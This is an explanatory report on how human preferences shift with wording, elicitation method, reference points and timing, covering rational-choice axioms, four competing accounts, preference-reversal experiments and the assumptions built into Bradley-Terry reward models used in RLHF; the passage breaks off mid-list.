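# Context-dependent and constructed preferences: framing, reference points, time inconsistency and what they mean for AI trained on human preferences

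## Preferences, choices and what it means for them to be consistent

A preference is a person's ranking of options, such as tea above coffee or a short commute above a large flat. Economists use preferences to predict what people will do, some philosophers hold that a life goes well to the extent that a person gets what she prefers, and developers of AI systems train language models on what people say they prefer. All of this is easiest if the ranking stays the same while someone measures it, but experiments since the 1970s give reason to doubt that it does. People's choices change with the wording of a question, the method of asking, the level from which they count gains and losses, and the time at which they choose. Researchers disagree about whether a settled ranking lies behind such choices or whether people form one when asked.

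In this report, a set of choices is inconsistent if it violates any of a short list of requirements from the theory of rational choice.

### Rankings, cycles and utility numbers

A person's ranking of options is complete if, for any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent between them. It is transitive if, whenever she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, calls both properties fundamental to utility theories.

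Completeness is a stronger condition than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of a person who cannot say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct. She has no ranking of the pair, which is not the same as indifference, since an indifferent person would happily let a coin decide. Some such gaps can be resolved in only one way on reflection, because the person had not yet worked out what she wanted. Others could be resolved in several ways, with nothing beforehand to determine which, and some are never resolved.

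Transitivity can fail for sensible reasons. In an example that the encyclopedia credits to the philosopher George Schumm, a shopper compares three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers box A to box B because A has the prettier red ball and the other colours look equally good to her. In the same way, she prefers B to C for B's green ball and C to A for C's blue one, so her preferences form a cycle.

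No utility function can represent the preferences of someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A utility function gives every option a number, with the preferred option of any pair getting the higher number. Preferring A to B therefore requires u(A) > u(B), and preferring B to C requires u(B) > u(C), so u(A) must be greater than u(C). But preferring C to A requires u(C) > u(A), which contradicts this. Stretching or shifting the scale doesn't remove the contradiction, because it depends only on the order of the numbers.

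If a ranking of finitely many options is complete and transitive, we can represent it with numbers by ordering the options from worst to best and counting up, giving ties the same number. These numbers record only the order, so scores of 3, 2 and 1 represent the same ranking as 100, 7 and 0.

The usual argument that cyclic preferences are irrational is the money pump. Suppose a stamp collector prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for any swap she regards as an improvement. Starting with stamp A, she pays a dealer to exchange A for C, then C for B, then B for A. She now has the stamp she started with and 30 cents less, and the dealer can begin again. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the argument assumes that she can rank combinations of stamps and money, and that some sum above zero is always worth paying for the next swap, however much she has already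 paid. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) uses such arguments to defend every axiom of expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk.

Expected utility extends the ranking to gambles. If a gamble yields outcome x₁ with probability p₁, x₂ with probability p₂, and so on, its expected utility is

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

and a person who satisfies the theory picks the gamble with the highest value. Here the numbers carry more than order. Suppose someone is indifferent between £40 for certain and a coin toss for £100 or nothing. Set u(£0) at 0 and u(£100) at 1. The coin toss then has an expected utility of 0.5, so u(£40) must be 0.5 as well, and the gap between £0 and £40 matters to her exactly as much as the gap between £40 and £100. The philosopher Frank Ramsey pioneered this way of measuring utility in the 1920s, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern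 refined it in 1944.

### The requirements that experiments test

Preferences can be inconsistent without forming cycles. Most of the experiments concern other requirements for consistency, which are so natural that theorists long left them unstated.

Description invariance means that two wordings of the same options lead to the same choice. A shopper who buys mince labelled "80% lean" should also buy it labelled "20% fat".

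Procedure invariance means that equivalent ways of asking people what they prefer give the same ranking. Someone who would choose a bicycle over a guitar should also name a higher price for the bicycle. Slovic compares this to finding the heavier of two objects, where a pan balance gives the same order as weighing each object separately on a sliding scale. Choosing is like using the pan balance, and pricing or rating is like using the sliding scale. But people's choices often disagree with their prices or ratings, most famously in preference reversals, where people choose one gamble but put a higher price on the other.

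Independence from irrelevant options means that adding or removing an option the person would not pick leaves her choice among the rest unchanged. A diner who chooses soup over salad should not switch to salad on learning that there is also fish, which she does not want. This requirement has well-known exceptions. In one case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a polite dinner guest declines the last apple in the bowl, but would have taken it had there been an orange beside it. The orange changes her choice even though she never wants it. It is hard to call her confused, because taking the last piece of fruit and taking one of two pieces are different acts, and the description "an apple" hides the difference. A good deal of later argument depends on this point, since any apparent inconsistency disappears if the options are described finely enough, and a theory that always allows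 finer descriptions cannot count any choice as inconsistent.

Constant discounting concerns time. On the model that the economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1937, a benefit loses the same proportion of its value for every unit of delay:

value now = value on receipt / (1 + r)^t

where r is the discount rate and t the delay. The consequence is that moving two dated options equally far into the future never changes their order. Take a person who prefers one apple today to two apples tomorrow. For her, 1 is greater than 2/(1 + r), so r is above 100% a day (she is very impatient). Now offer her one apple in 50 days or two in 51. Both values shrink by the same factor, (1 + r)^50, so she must still take the single apple. Many people would wait the extra day at that distance. If they then feel on day 50 as they feel about today and tomorrow, they will abandon their own plan without having learned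 anything new, which is what economists call time inconsistency.

It is less clear whether rationality requires constant discounting. Many economists treat it as the rational standard, but Samuelson himself denied any link between his discounting model and welfare, and some philosophers think a rational person would give no weight to mere delay.

### Stated and revealed preference

We can find out what someone prefers by asking her, which yields a stated preference, or by inferring a ranking from what she chooses, which yields a revealed preference. The simplest inference rule is that she ranks X at least as high as Y if she ever picked X when Y was available.

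In 1938 Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice and dropping the idea of preference as a mental state. Most economists did not go that far, with good reason. Choices depend on beliefs as well as wants. If a student picks a course because she wrongly expects it to lead to a job, an observer cannot separate what she wants from what she believes by looking at the choice alone. People also have preferences over things they never get to choose between, such as which lottery ticket wins. An investigator has to ask about those preferences, but answers can be careless, polite or strategic in a way that purchases usually are not.

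The distinction is less clear in AI training data. A paid rater who marks one of two AI answers as better is stating a preference, even though the act looks like a choice. She does not have to live with the answer she picks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) likewise describes its procedure as aligning a model to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly the project's raters and researchers.

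### How human preferences enter the training of a language model

The technique behind that remark is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed that it could work at scale in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). To train simulated robots and Atari-playing programs without writing down a goal, they showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. Contractors typically took three to five seconds to answer. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and called the result InstructGPT. They first trained the model to imitate example answers that people had written. RLHF itself then has three steps.

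1. People compare answers. The team had hired 40 contractors, who ranked several answers to the same prompt. A ranking of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons.
2. A reward model learns to predict the comparisons. It is itself a neural network, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The training set for this step covered about 33,000 prompts.
3. The language model trains against the reward model. It produces answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No human rates anything at this stage.

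Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the original GPT-3 about 85% of the time. The tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) still presents InstructGPT's training sequence as the standard pipeline. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) point out in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that these methods also need an assumption about how people's preferences produce their choices.

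That assumption is usually the Bradley-Terry model. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952, according to the survey by Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. Give each answer a score s. The probability that a person chooses A over B is then the logistic function of the difference:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

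Equal scores give a 50% probability of choosing A, and the probability rises towards 100% as A's score increases relative to B's. Chess ratings work the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. The score gap can also be calculated from people's choices, as the natural logarithm of the odds that they choose A. If people choose A over B 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1 and the score gap is ln 3, or about 1.10. Adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, because the predictions depend only on the gaps between scores.

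Fitting the reward model means finding scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the answer the person chose. When A scores 1.10 higher than B, the penalty is 0.29 if the person chose A and 1.39 if they chose B. Training lowers the total penalty, so a surprising choice changes the scores more than an expected one.

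### What the formula takes for granted

Zeng and colleagues derive the Bradley-Terry formula from a model of how a person chooses between two options. Each option has a fixed value for her. When she chooses, a random disturbance is added to each value, and she picks the option with the higher total. If the disturbances are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the formula follows exactly. The model therefore already includes an answer to the disputed question, which is that she has a settled ranking and variation in her choices is noise around it.

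Because each answer has a single score, the model requires preferences to be transitive and also determines how strong they must be. If people choose A over B 75% of the time and B over C 75% of the time, the two score gaps of 1.10 add up to 2.20, and the formula predicts that they choose A over C 90% of the time. Under this model, any other observed share for A over C is sampling error. The model cannot represent cycles, which can arise even when every rater is perfectly consistent. If three raters have the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two out of three prefer A to B, two out of three prefer B to C, and two out of three prefer C to A. The best the formula can do is give all three answers the same score and predict 50% for every pair, although the actual share is two-thirds each time.

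Assigning a probability to every pair assumes completeness, because it leaves no room for the answer "I cannot compare these". Christiano and colleagues let their contractors give that answer but left those pairs out of the data, so a reward model trained this way is trained on no record of gaps in anyone's ranking. They recorded "equally good" as an even split. They also allowed for human error by assuming that 10% of responses are random, so the predicted probability of choosing either option never rises above 95%, however large the difference in reward.

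Independence from irrelevant options holds because an answer's score does not depend on the other answers available. Fang and colleagues connect this to the psychologist Duncan Luce's axiom that the relative chance of picking one option over another does not depend on what else is on offer. In the standard objection, a commuter is equally likely to drive or take a red bus. If the bus company adds an identical blue bus, the axiom gives each option a one-third chance, but common sense suggests that the chance of driving should stay at one half.

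The two invariance requirements enter by omission. The score depends on the prompt and the answer. The question put to the rater, the layout of the screen and the order of the answers appear nowhere in the formula. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call it a "strong assumption" that the interface either does not matter or is good enough to draw out stable preferences. (The formula does not force two paraphrases of the same answer to have equal scores, so a reward model can learn to favour one wording over another.)

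Constant discounting is relevant when people judge sequences of events, but not when a rater compares two short answers. Christiano and colleagues added up the reward over a clip without discounting, and noted that this treats the person as indifferent to when things happen in the clip.

Finally, the usual version fits one set of scores to everybody. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists among the model's assumptions that annotators do not differ, and adds that such assumptions often fail in practice. This makes a score gap hard to interpret. A 75% share for A gives a gap of 1.10, but that share could come from people who all lean mildly towards A, or from a group in which three people in four always choose A and the fourth never does. It could also come from a rater with no view who always clicks on the left, if A was on the left three times out of four. Ghafouri, Choi and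 colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, accept that a person who chooses A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth training on. They object that the model cannot distinguish her from someone who has no preference or who is reacting to the wording or the order.

More data would average out random error, but systematic shifts are harder to handle because collecting more data in the same way only gives a more precise estimate of the shifted result. Slovic asked in what sense people's preferences exist if their rankings change with the method of asking. This is a practical question for anyone building an AI system, because if people's choices break these requirements, there may be no preference for the system to serve.

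## Four accounts of why choices shift with context

Whether a person has a preference behind their shifting choices depends on why the choices shift, and researchers have four main explanations. Suppose a shopper buys mince labelled "80% lean" but not the same mince labelled "20% fat". On the noise view, she has a settled taste in mince, and at least one of the labels led her to misjudge the meat. On the non-standard preference view, she made no error, because she ranks options by whether they fall above or below a reference point, and the two labels gave her different reference points. On the construction view, she had no ranking of this mince until the label prompted her to form one. On the information view, she reasonably took the shop's choice of label as a hint about the meat.

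### Settled preferences, expressed with error

The noise view grows out of economists' habit of treating tastes as fixed. George Stigler and Gary Becker defended the boldest form of this assumption in 1977. They held that tastes are stable over time and differ little between people, so when someone's behaviour changes, an economist should look for a change in prices, income or knowledge. The rule is appealing because "her tastes changed" can account for any behaviour after the fact, and so explains very little.

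In *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), the experimental economist Charles Plott defended settled preferences against the laboratory evidence. His discovered preference hypothesis holds that people have coherent preferences but may not act on them straight away. In an unfamiliar task they are open to all kinds of bias, but with enough experience and enough at stake they come to make what Plott calls "considered choices", which reflect their stable preferences. For example, a diner may order badly on her first visit to an Ethiopian restaurant and well on her tenth, and it is natural to say that she has found out what she likes. Sugden (2024), in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, reports that Plott concluded psychology is useful mainly for explaining departures from the rational pattern.

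In *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets*, Plott accepts that direct tests can reject the theory of rational behaviour. He says economists keep the theory because no alternative does as much, and points to its success in modelling speculation and bidding.

Economists quantify the noise view with random utility, the model of fixed values and random disturbances behind the Bradley-Terry formula. Daniel McFadden made it a practical tool for predicting choices between separate alternatives. In his account in Access Magazine, the randomness comes from differences in taste across a population. Raising the cost of one alternative leads some people to switch, so the share who choose it falls predictably.

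Random utility explains why a person's choices vary randomly, but it has trouble explaining why they shift systematically with context. If A is worth more to someone than B, and the disturbances to both follow the same distribution, she will pick A more than half the time. The model doesn't explain why she would mostly pick A under one wording and mostly B under another.

### How noise produces a lean as well as a scatter

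Newer models put the noise earlier, in how the person perceives the options. *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Khaw, Li and Woodford, 2021) starts from experiments in which people see a cloud of dots too briefly to count them. People overestimate the number of dots in small clouds (of more than about five dots) and underestimate it in large ones. The number at which they switch from overestimating to underestimating depends on the range used in the experiment, so it differs between a test with 1 to 30 dots and one with 1 to 100.

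A sensible guesser would show this bias. Suppose most of the clouds in a test contain around 50 dots, and someone gets the impression that one contains 90. She will do better on average by guessing a little under 90, because an impression that large is more likely to be an overestimate than an underestimate. The blurrier her impressions are, the closer to 50 she should guess.

Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, apply the same idea to decisions. A person has some best answer, the one she would give if she could work the problem out perfectly. Her thinking produces only a rough estimate of it, which is right on average. She also has a default, the answer she would give without thinking. What she says is a mixture of the two:

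answer = w × (rough estimate) + (1 − w) × (default)

The weight w lies between 0 and 1, and falls as her thinking gets noisier. Because the rough estimate is right on average, her average answer is

average answer = w × (best answer) + (1 − w) × (default)

A ticket with a 5% chance of paying $20 is worth $1 to a person who cares only about the average payout. Suppose her default is $10 and w is 0.6.

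1. Her thinking gives $0 on one occasion and $2 on another. These estimates scatter around $1, which is correct.
2. She leans towards the default. Her answers are 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = $4.00 and 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 = $5.20.
3. Her average answer is $4.60. Asking her a hundred more times would give a more precise estimate of $4.60 and come no closer to $1.

If the chance of winning is 95%, the ticket is worth $19, but her average answer is $15.40. She therefore overvalues long shots and undervalues near-certainties, even though she neither likes nor dislikes risk.

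Context can change either the default or w, even when her taste stays the same. A question that suggests a default of $4 would lower her average answer for the first ticket to $2.20, and a harder version of the problem that cut w to 0.3 would raise it to $7.30. Enke and Graeber offer no theory of where defaults come from, and assume only that they lie somewhere in the middle of the range. They also point out that her average answers would be the same if she thought the problem through with probability w and otherwise answered at random around the default.

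Khaw and colleagues use shrinkage of this kind to explain why people turn down small bets at good odds. In a 1951 experiment, Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee asked people whether they would pay 5 cents for an even chance of winning a larger sum. The bet is fair if the prize is 10 cents, but one subject did not accept half the time until the prize reached about 10.7 cents. Expected utility theory cannot easily explain this, because winning or losing a few cents makes almost no difference to anyone's wealth. A utility function curved enough to produce such caution over cents would also make the person refuse extremely favourable bets over larger sums.

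In the model, people sense amounts of money on a logarithmic scale, on which doubling a sum always adds the same distance. The weight they give to what they sense is

w = σ² / (σ² + ν²)

where σ is the spread of the amounts they expect to meet and ν is the blur in their sense of any one amount. Shrinkage makes the ratio between two sums look smaller than it is, so a prize of twice the sure amount seems to be less than twice. If p is the chance of winning, the person is indifferent when

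prize / sure amount = (1/p)^(1/w)

With an even chance and no blur, w is 1 and the prize must be double the sure amount. If w is 0.9, the prize must be 2.16 times the sure amount. The model predicts that this margin is the same percentage for small bets of any size. Khaw and colleagues tested this prediction on 20 Columbia University students, who each made several hundred choices between a sure sum, from $5.55 to $31.40, and a 58% chance of a larger one. How often the students gambled depended almost entirely on the ratio of the two sums, though choices at the highest sure sum departed somewhat from this pattern. Students whose choices were more random also tended to be more cautious. A single source of noise would produce both the randomness and the caution, whereas a taste for safety gives no reason to expect the link.

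Enke and Graeber looked for the noise by asking about it. After people had put a value on a lottery, they stated how certain they were that its true value to them lay within 50 cents of their answer. The experiments had more than 3,000 participants, and people admitted some doubt about over 80% of the lotteries. The more doubt they had, the more their answers bunched towards the middle. Where they had none, the typical answer showed essentially no distortion of the probabilities. (Bunching also increased when Enke and Graeber made the problems harder.)

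The same researchers have extended the noise view to other shifts. Enke and Graeber, in *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice*, argue that people who are unsure treat different delays as partly alike, which makes them look very impatient over short periods and less so over long ones. Khaw, Li and Woodford (2022), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, present a model that predicts the size of the stakes will affect people's attitude to risk more when they name a price than when they choose.

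### Settled preferences of an unusual shape

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman objected to Plott's view that rational behaviour needs no explanation and psychology accounts for the lapses. As Sugden recounts, Kahneman compared this to a science of vision that studied only illusions. People overestimate distances in fog because they use blur as one cue to distance, and the same cue helps them judge well on a clear day. A good theory should explain both accurate and inaccurate judgements. The newer noise models arguably meet this requirement, since a single process produces both. Kahneman and Amos Tversky had met it in 1979 by changing the description of what people want.

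Their prospect theory holds that people value changes from a reference point rather than final states, and that the weight they give an outcome differs from its stated probability. Suppose one person receives £1,000 and must then choose between £500 more for certain and a coin toss for £1,000 more or nothing. Another receives £2,000 and must choose between giving back £500 for certain and a coin toss to give back £1,000 or nothing. Both are choosing between ending up with £1,500 for certain and an even chance of £1,000 or £2,000. Prospect theory predicts that the first person will tend to take the sure thing and the second will tend to gamble, because in choices of this kind people avoid risks when facing gains and take them when facing losses.

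Others have since filled in parts that the theory left open. Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed in 2006 that the reference point is what a person recently expected to get, so a worker who was counting on a £2,000 bonus may experience £1,500 as a loss. David Laibson's 1997 model of choices over time adds extra weight on the present to ordinary discounting. Someone with such preferences may plan to save next month and then spend instead when the month comes. If she foresees this, she has a reason to put her savings where she can't easily withdraw them.

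On this view, a person who ends up with £1,500 after giving back £500 is not in the same position as someone who reached the same sum through a gain, because her disappointment is part of what happened to her. The polite guest who leaves the last apple can be defended in a similar way, but both defences risk excusing every inconsistency. People who hold the non-standard preference view avoid this by specifying in advance a rule for the reference point and a few quantities, such as the extra weight a person puts on losses (loss aversion) and on the present (present bias). They then use these to predict choices that nobody has yet observed. If the same quantities keep predicting a person's choices accurately, there is a good case for calling them part of what she wants.

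Prospect theory and the noise view disagree most sharply about data that both explain. People often behave as if a 5% chance were larger than it is and a 95% chance smaller. Prospect theory describes this with a weighting curve, which many later models treat as a fixed trait and some treat as a matter of taste. Enke and Graeber attribute the curve to shrinkage, which should increase when a problem becomes harder to calculate, whereas a fixed trait should stay the same.

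### Preferences formed when someone asks

Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler explained the construction view with a story about three baseball umpires, which Slovic quotes at the head of his review. The first says he calls pitches as he sees them. In his view, each pitch is a ball or a strike before he calls it, but he may get it wrong, as people may misreport their own temperature. The second says he calls them as they are, like someone who knows her values as directly as she knows the multiplication table. The third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." The noise view matches the first umpire, and the non-standard preference view is perhaps closest to the second. Tversky and Thaler thought the research best fitted the third.

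Slovic limits the claim to choices that are complex, important and unfamiliar, where it is easiest to accept. His examples include jobs, homes, surgical treatments and gambles. People work out their answers to such questions with whatever method suits the occasion rather than reading them off a "master list", which is why John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson speak of an "adaptive decision maker". Slovic lists several methods. People start from a number in front of them and adjust it, go by the most important feature, or ignore whatever the options have in common. They also add considerations until one option looks better in every respect, which spares them a painful trade-off.

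Suppose someone is comparing a flat that is closer to work with one that has an extra room. She has never had to decide how much extra commuting time she would accept for more space. If a friend asks which flat she wants, she may go by whichever feature matters more to her and pick the one closer to work. If the friend asks what rent would make the two equally good, she may start from an advertised rent and adjust it, and her answer may imply that she prefers the larger flat. On the construction view, she forms a preference in answering each question, using a different method each time, so neither answer distorts a ranking she already had.

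This matters in practice to anyone who measures values. Economists have long asked people what they would pay to protect a wetland or clean the air, assuming they already have an amount in mind. Slovic and his colleagues Robin Gregory and Sarah Lichtenstein argued that few people do, and that the designer of such a survey should work like an architect, helping people build a value they can defend, rather than like an archaeologist uncovering one. The psychologist David Krantz went further and suggested that people may have nothing to maximise. In his view, they have many goals with no common measure, and they do and should treat decisions as problems to solve.

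*Values and preferences* (2011) distinguishes two meanings of "constructed" in this literature. The first is that a preference changes with context. The review argues that all preferences are constructed in this sense, because context affects people's goals and nearly everything else about a choice. The second is that a person calculates a preference while choosing. How much people do this depends on their goals, their experience and the limits of their attention.

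Neither kind of construction implies the other. Someone who always wants soup in cold weather and salad in hot weather has a context-sensitive preference that requires no calculation. Someone who works out afresh each year which insurance policy suits her may reach the same answer every time, however the brochure is laid out. An experiment in which wording changes people's choices is therefore evidence that they are sensitive to context, but not that they calculated anything. The third umpire's claim combines the two, since it holds that people work out what they want when asked, and that the result depends on details of how they are asked that they would not think important.

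### Wording as evidence

The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie question whether the two mince labels give a shopper the same information. Each label logically implies the other, but someone chose which one to print. People tend to make such choices for a reason, so the choice itself may tell the shopper something.

Suppose a shopper does not know whether 80% lean is good for mince, and thinks it equally likely to be better or worse than usual. From experience, she believes that shops advertise the lean share 70% of the time when their meat is leaner than usual and 40% of the time when it is fattier. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, gives her

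P(leaner than usual, given a "lean" label) = (0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 64%

The same calculation for a "fat" label, with 30% and 60% in place of 70% and 40%, gives 33%. The two labels state the same fact about the meat but lead her to quite different beliefs about how it compares with other meat, so it makes sense for her to buy under one label and not the other. Description invariance assumes that a description conveys only its literal content, but these labels convey more than that.

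People are likely to make such inferences in laboratory experiments, where the options are often unfamiliar and sometimes invented, so participants have little else to go on. Defenders of the information view accept that people form many preferences on the spot, and ask whether they do so sensibly. Their test is whether a change in someone's choice goes with a reasonable change in her beliefs.

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez defends a related position in which the person learns no new facts. His central example is Agamemnon, the king of Greek tragedy who must sacrifice his daughter before his fleet can sail. Agamemnon would rather follow the goddess Artemis's will than fail his people, and would rather fail his people than murder his daughter. He knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. Bermúdez argues that these preferences can be rational, because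 each description draws attention to a real reason and no single description captures all of his reasons.

### Where the accounts overlap and how to tell them apart

All four accounts could be true of the same person. She may know how she likes her coffee but occasionally order the wrong thing, hate losing money more than she enjoys winning it, have no view about pensions until a form asks for one, and take the form's pre-ticked box as advice. The accounts can also combine in a single choice. Enke and Graeber's formula does not specify where the default comes from. If it comes from a sensible reading of the wording, the noise view and the information view describe the same answer.

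The account that best fits a person may also change with experience. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, describe a middle position on which people construct preferences in a new domain and gradually settle into stable ones. They tested this with unpleasant noises, because nobody had preferences about them yet. Each noise had a loudness, a length and a number of points that counted towards the listener's pay. The 84 students began with 20 rounds of practice. One group only read descriptions of the noises, and another also heard them. The other two groups chose between pairs of noises. One of these groups had easy choices, in which the noises were equally loud and long but one paid less, and the other had choices that involved trade-offs. Everyone then compared ten new noises in all 45 possible pairs. Preferences settled fastest among the students who had faced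 trade-offs.

Plott could say these students were discovering what they liked, and Slovic could say they were constructing it. Both expect stable preferences, so stability alone can't show which of them is right. If a student is discovering a preference, she should reach the same ranking whatever route she takes, but if she is constructing one, an early accident, such as which noises she heard first, could leave her with a lasting ranking she would not otherwise have had.

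A second test is to show people both versions of a choice. On the noise view, the comparison should expose the error and shrink the effect. Sher and McKenzie's account also implies that the effect should shrink, because a speaker who uses both wordings is no longer hinting at anything. On their account, it should also shrink if people learn that a coin toss picked the wording, which the other accounts give no reason to expect. Bermúdez's Agamemnon already sees both descriptions, so his conflict should remain.

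People's reactions to seeing both versions of a problem also help to distinguish the accounts. Kahneman and Tversky wrote in 1979 that people normally correct such anomalies once they notice them, though Sugden suspects that this was a tactical concession to economists. On a strict preference reading, people who really mind losses would have nothing to correct. Kahneman later told Sugden about two informal observations that point in different directions. In one, people imagined losing either a theatre ticket or the same amount of cash, and said whether they would buy a ticket. Those who refused after losing the ticket often changed their minds once they had considered the cash, but people who met the questions in the opposite order stayed with their decision to buy. People seemed to regard buying as the better answer. The other problem described the same medical outcomes as lives saved or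 as lives lost. People who saw that they had answered inconsistently were "dumbfounded", and neither answer struck them as the true one. The ticket problem fits the noise view and the lives problem fits the construction view, which suggests that the right account may vary from problem to problem.

| Account | Does the effect fade with experience? | Does it survive when people see both versions? | Do people call it a mistake? | Does one model fit across settings? |
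|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise view | Yes, given feedback and enough at stake | It should shrink, though some scatter remains | Yes | Yes: one set of tastes, with more error in harder problems |
| Non-standard preference view | No, unless the reference point moves | Yes, if each version still sets its own reference point | No on a strict reading; Kahneman and Tversky expected people to correct it | Yes, with the same quantities for the same person |
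| Construction view | Yes in familiar domains, but it returns with new kinds of option | It varies: people may look for a reason to be consistent, or get stuck | Often they have no settled view | No: the method people use depends on the task |
| Information view | Only if people learn that the wording tells them nothing, or come to know the options directly | No for Sher and McKenzie; yes for Bermúdez | No | One rule for revising beliefs, but what a wording suggests differs by setting |

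## How the method of asking and the options on offer change the answer

In the 1960s the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic noticed that people's choices between gambles depended mostly on the chances of winning, while the prices they put on gambles depended mostly on the sums of money. If so, it should be possible to design two bets such that the same person chooses one and puts a higher price on the other. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, tried this with pairs like the following:

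- a safer bet, with a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a riskier bet, with a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

On average the two pay almost exactly the same:

safer bet: 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95

riskier bet: 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94

In the first experiment, 173 male students picked the bet they would rather play from each pair. After about an hour of other work, they imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. They chose the safer and riskier bets about equally often, but priced the riskier bet higher 88% of the time. In every pair where they had chosen the safer bet, 127 of the students (73%) later priced the riskier one higher. Students rarely chose the riskier bet and then priced the safer one higher.

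| Experiment | People | Price requested | Money | Reversals after choosing the safer bet | Reversals after choosing the riskier bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 173 | Selling | Imaginary | 83% | 6% |
| 2 | 66 | Buying | Imaginary | 51% | 27% |
| 3 | 14 | Selling | Real | 56% | 11% |

The third experiment used a roulette wheel and a pricing method that rewards people for stating their true price. A person names a selling price for a bet, and the wheel then produces a random offer. If the offer is at least as high as her price, she sells the bet for the amount offered. Otherwise, she plays it. Suppose a bet is worth $4 to her but she asks for $6. If the offer is $5, she keeps a bet she values at less than the offer. The experimenters explained this at length, let people practise, and had them make each choice and set each price three times, with reminders of their earlier answers. Of the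 14 people, 11 still reversed at least once in the predicted direction.

Lichtenstein and Slovic then tried to talk those 11 out of their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so only after seeing how the experimenter could use their answers as a money pump. The other two insisted that both answers reflected how they felt. One participant explained that his assessment of a bet changed when "it wasn't being compared with something". Most of the group were therefore willing to correct the reversal, as the noise view predicts, though the interviewers were pressing them to do so.

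### Why random error is not enough

A defender of settled preferences could reply that the students were careless. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested this with a simple noise model. Some proportion p of preferences truly favour the safer bet. People report the opposite of their true preference with one fixed probability when choosing and another when pricing. The model has three unknowns, and the data supply enough numbers to solve for them:

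| | Higher price on safer bet | Higher price on riskier bet |
|---|---|---|
| Chose safer bet | a = 8.5% | b = 42.5% |
| Chose riskier bet | c = 3.1% | d = 45.9% |

Eliminating the two error rates leaves

p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c))

With these figures the right-hand side is about 0.29. But p(1 − p) cannot exceed 0.25, its value when p is one half, so no combination of true preferences and error rates fits the data. The other two experiments also gave values above 0.25.

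Random error pulls a percentage towards 50%. The safer bet got the higher price only 12% of the time, so if random error explained the mismatch between prices and choices, most people would have to truly prefer the riskier bet, and the even split in their choices would have to come from choosing almost at random. Their choices would then not predict their prices. But students priced the safer bet higher 17% of the time when they had chosen it and only 6% of the time when they had not. They also didn't feel that they were choosing at random. They rated the strength of their preferences from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong), and the average for choices of the safer bet was 3.1, whether or not the prices later agreed.

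Economists were slow to accept the result. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Grether and Plott (1979) set out to "discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". (Plott later proposed the discovered preference hypothesis.) They listed 13 criticisms and possible artefacts. For instance, people might not be trying, might ask high selling prices out of bargaining habit, might be indifferent but have no way to say so, or might behave oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. Grether and Plott paid people according to their answers, let them express indifference, controlled for the order of the tasks and for what people had already won, and had economists run the sessions. The reversals persisted. They concluded that the problem went deeper than a lack of transitivity, and that perhaps "no optimization principles of any sort" lay behind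 even simple choices. Lichtenstein and Slovic meanwhile found the same pattern among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino.

### A cycle in preferences, or two different rankings

A reversal can happen either because a person's preferences form a cycle or because choosing and pricing give different rankings, each of which is internally consistent. Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, and separately Peter Fishburn, favoured the first explanation and proposed theories in which people have settled preferences that need not be transitive. These theories fall under the non-standard preference view.

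Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman found a way to separate the two explanations in 1990, which Slovic describes. They added choices between each bet and a sum of cash fixed in advance, then looked at reversals in which the cash fell between the person's two prices. Suppose someone chooses the safer bet over the riskier one, but prices the safer bet at $3.80 and the riskier one at $6, and the cash is $5. Her choices between the cash and each bet then show what went wrong:

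- If she takes the riskier bet over $5, and $5 over the safer bet, her choices form a cycle, because she has also chosen the safer bet over the riskier one.
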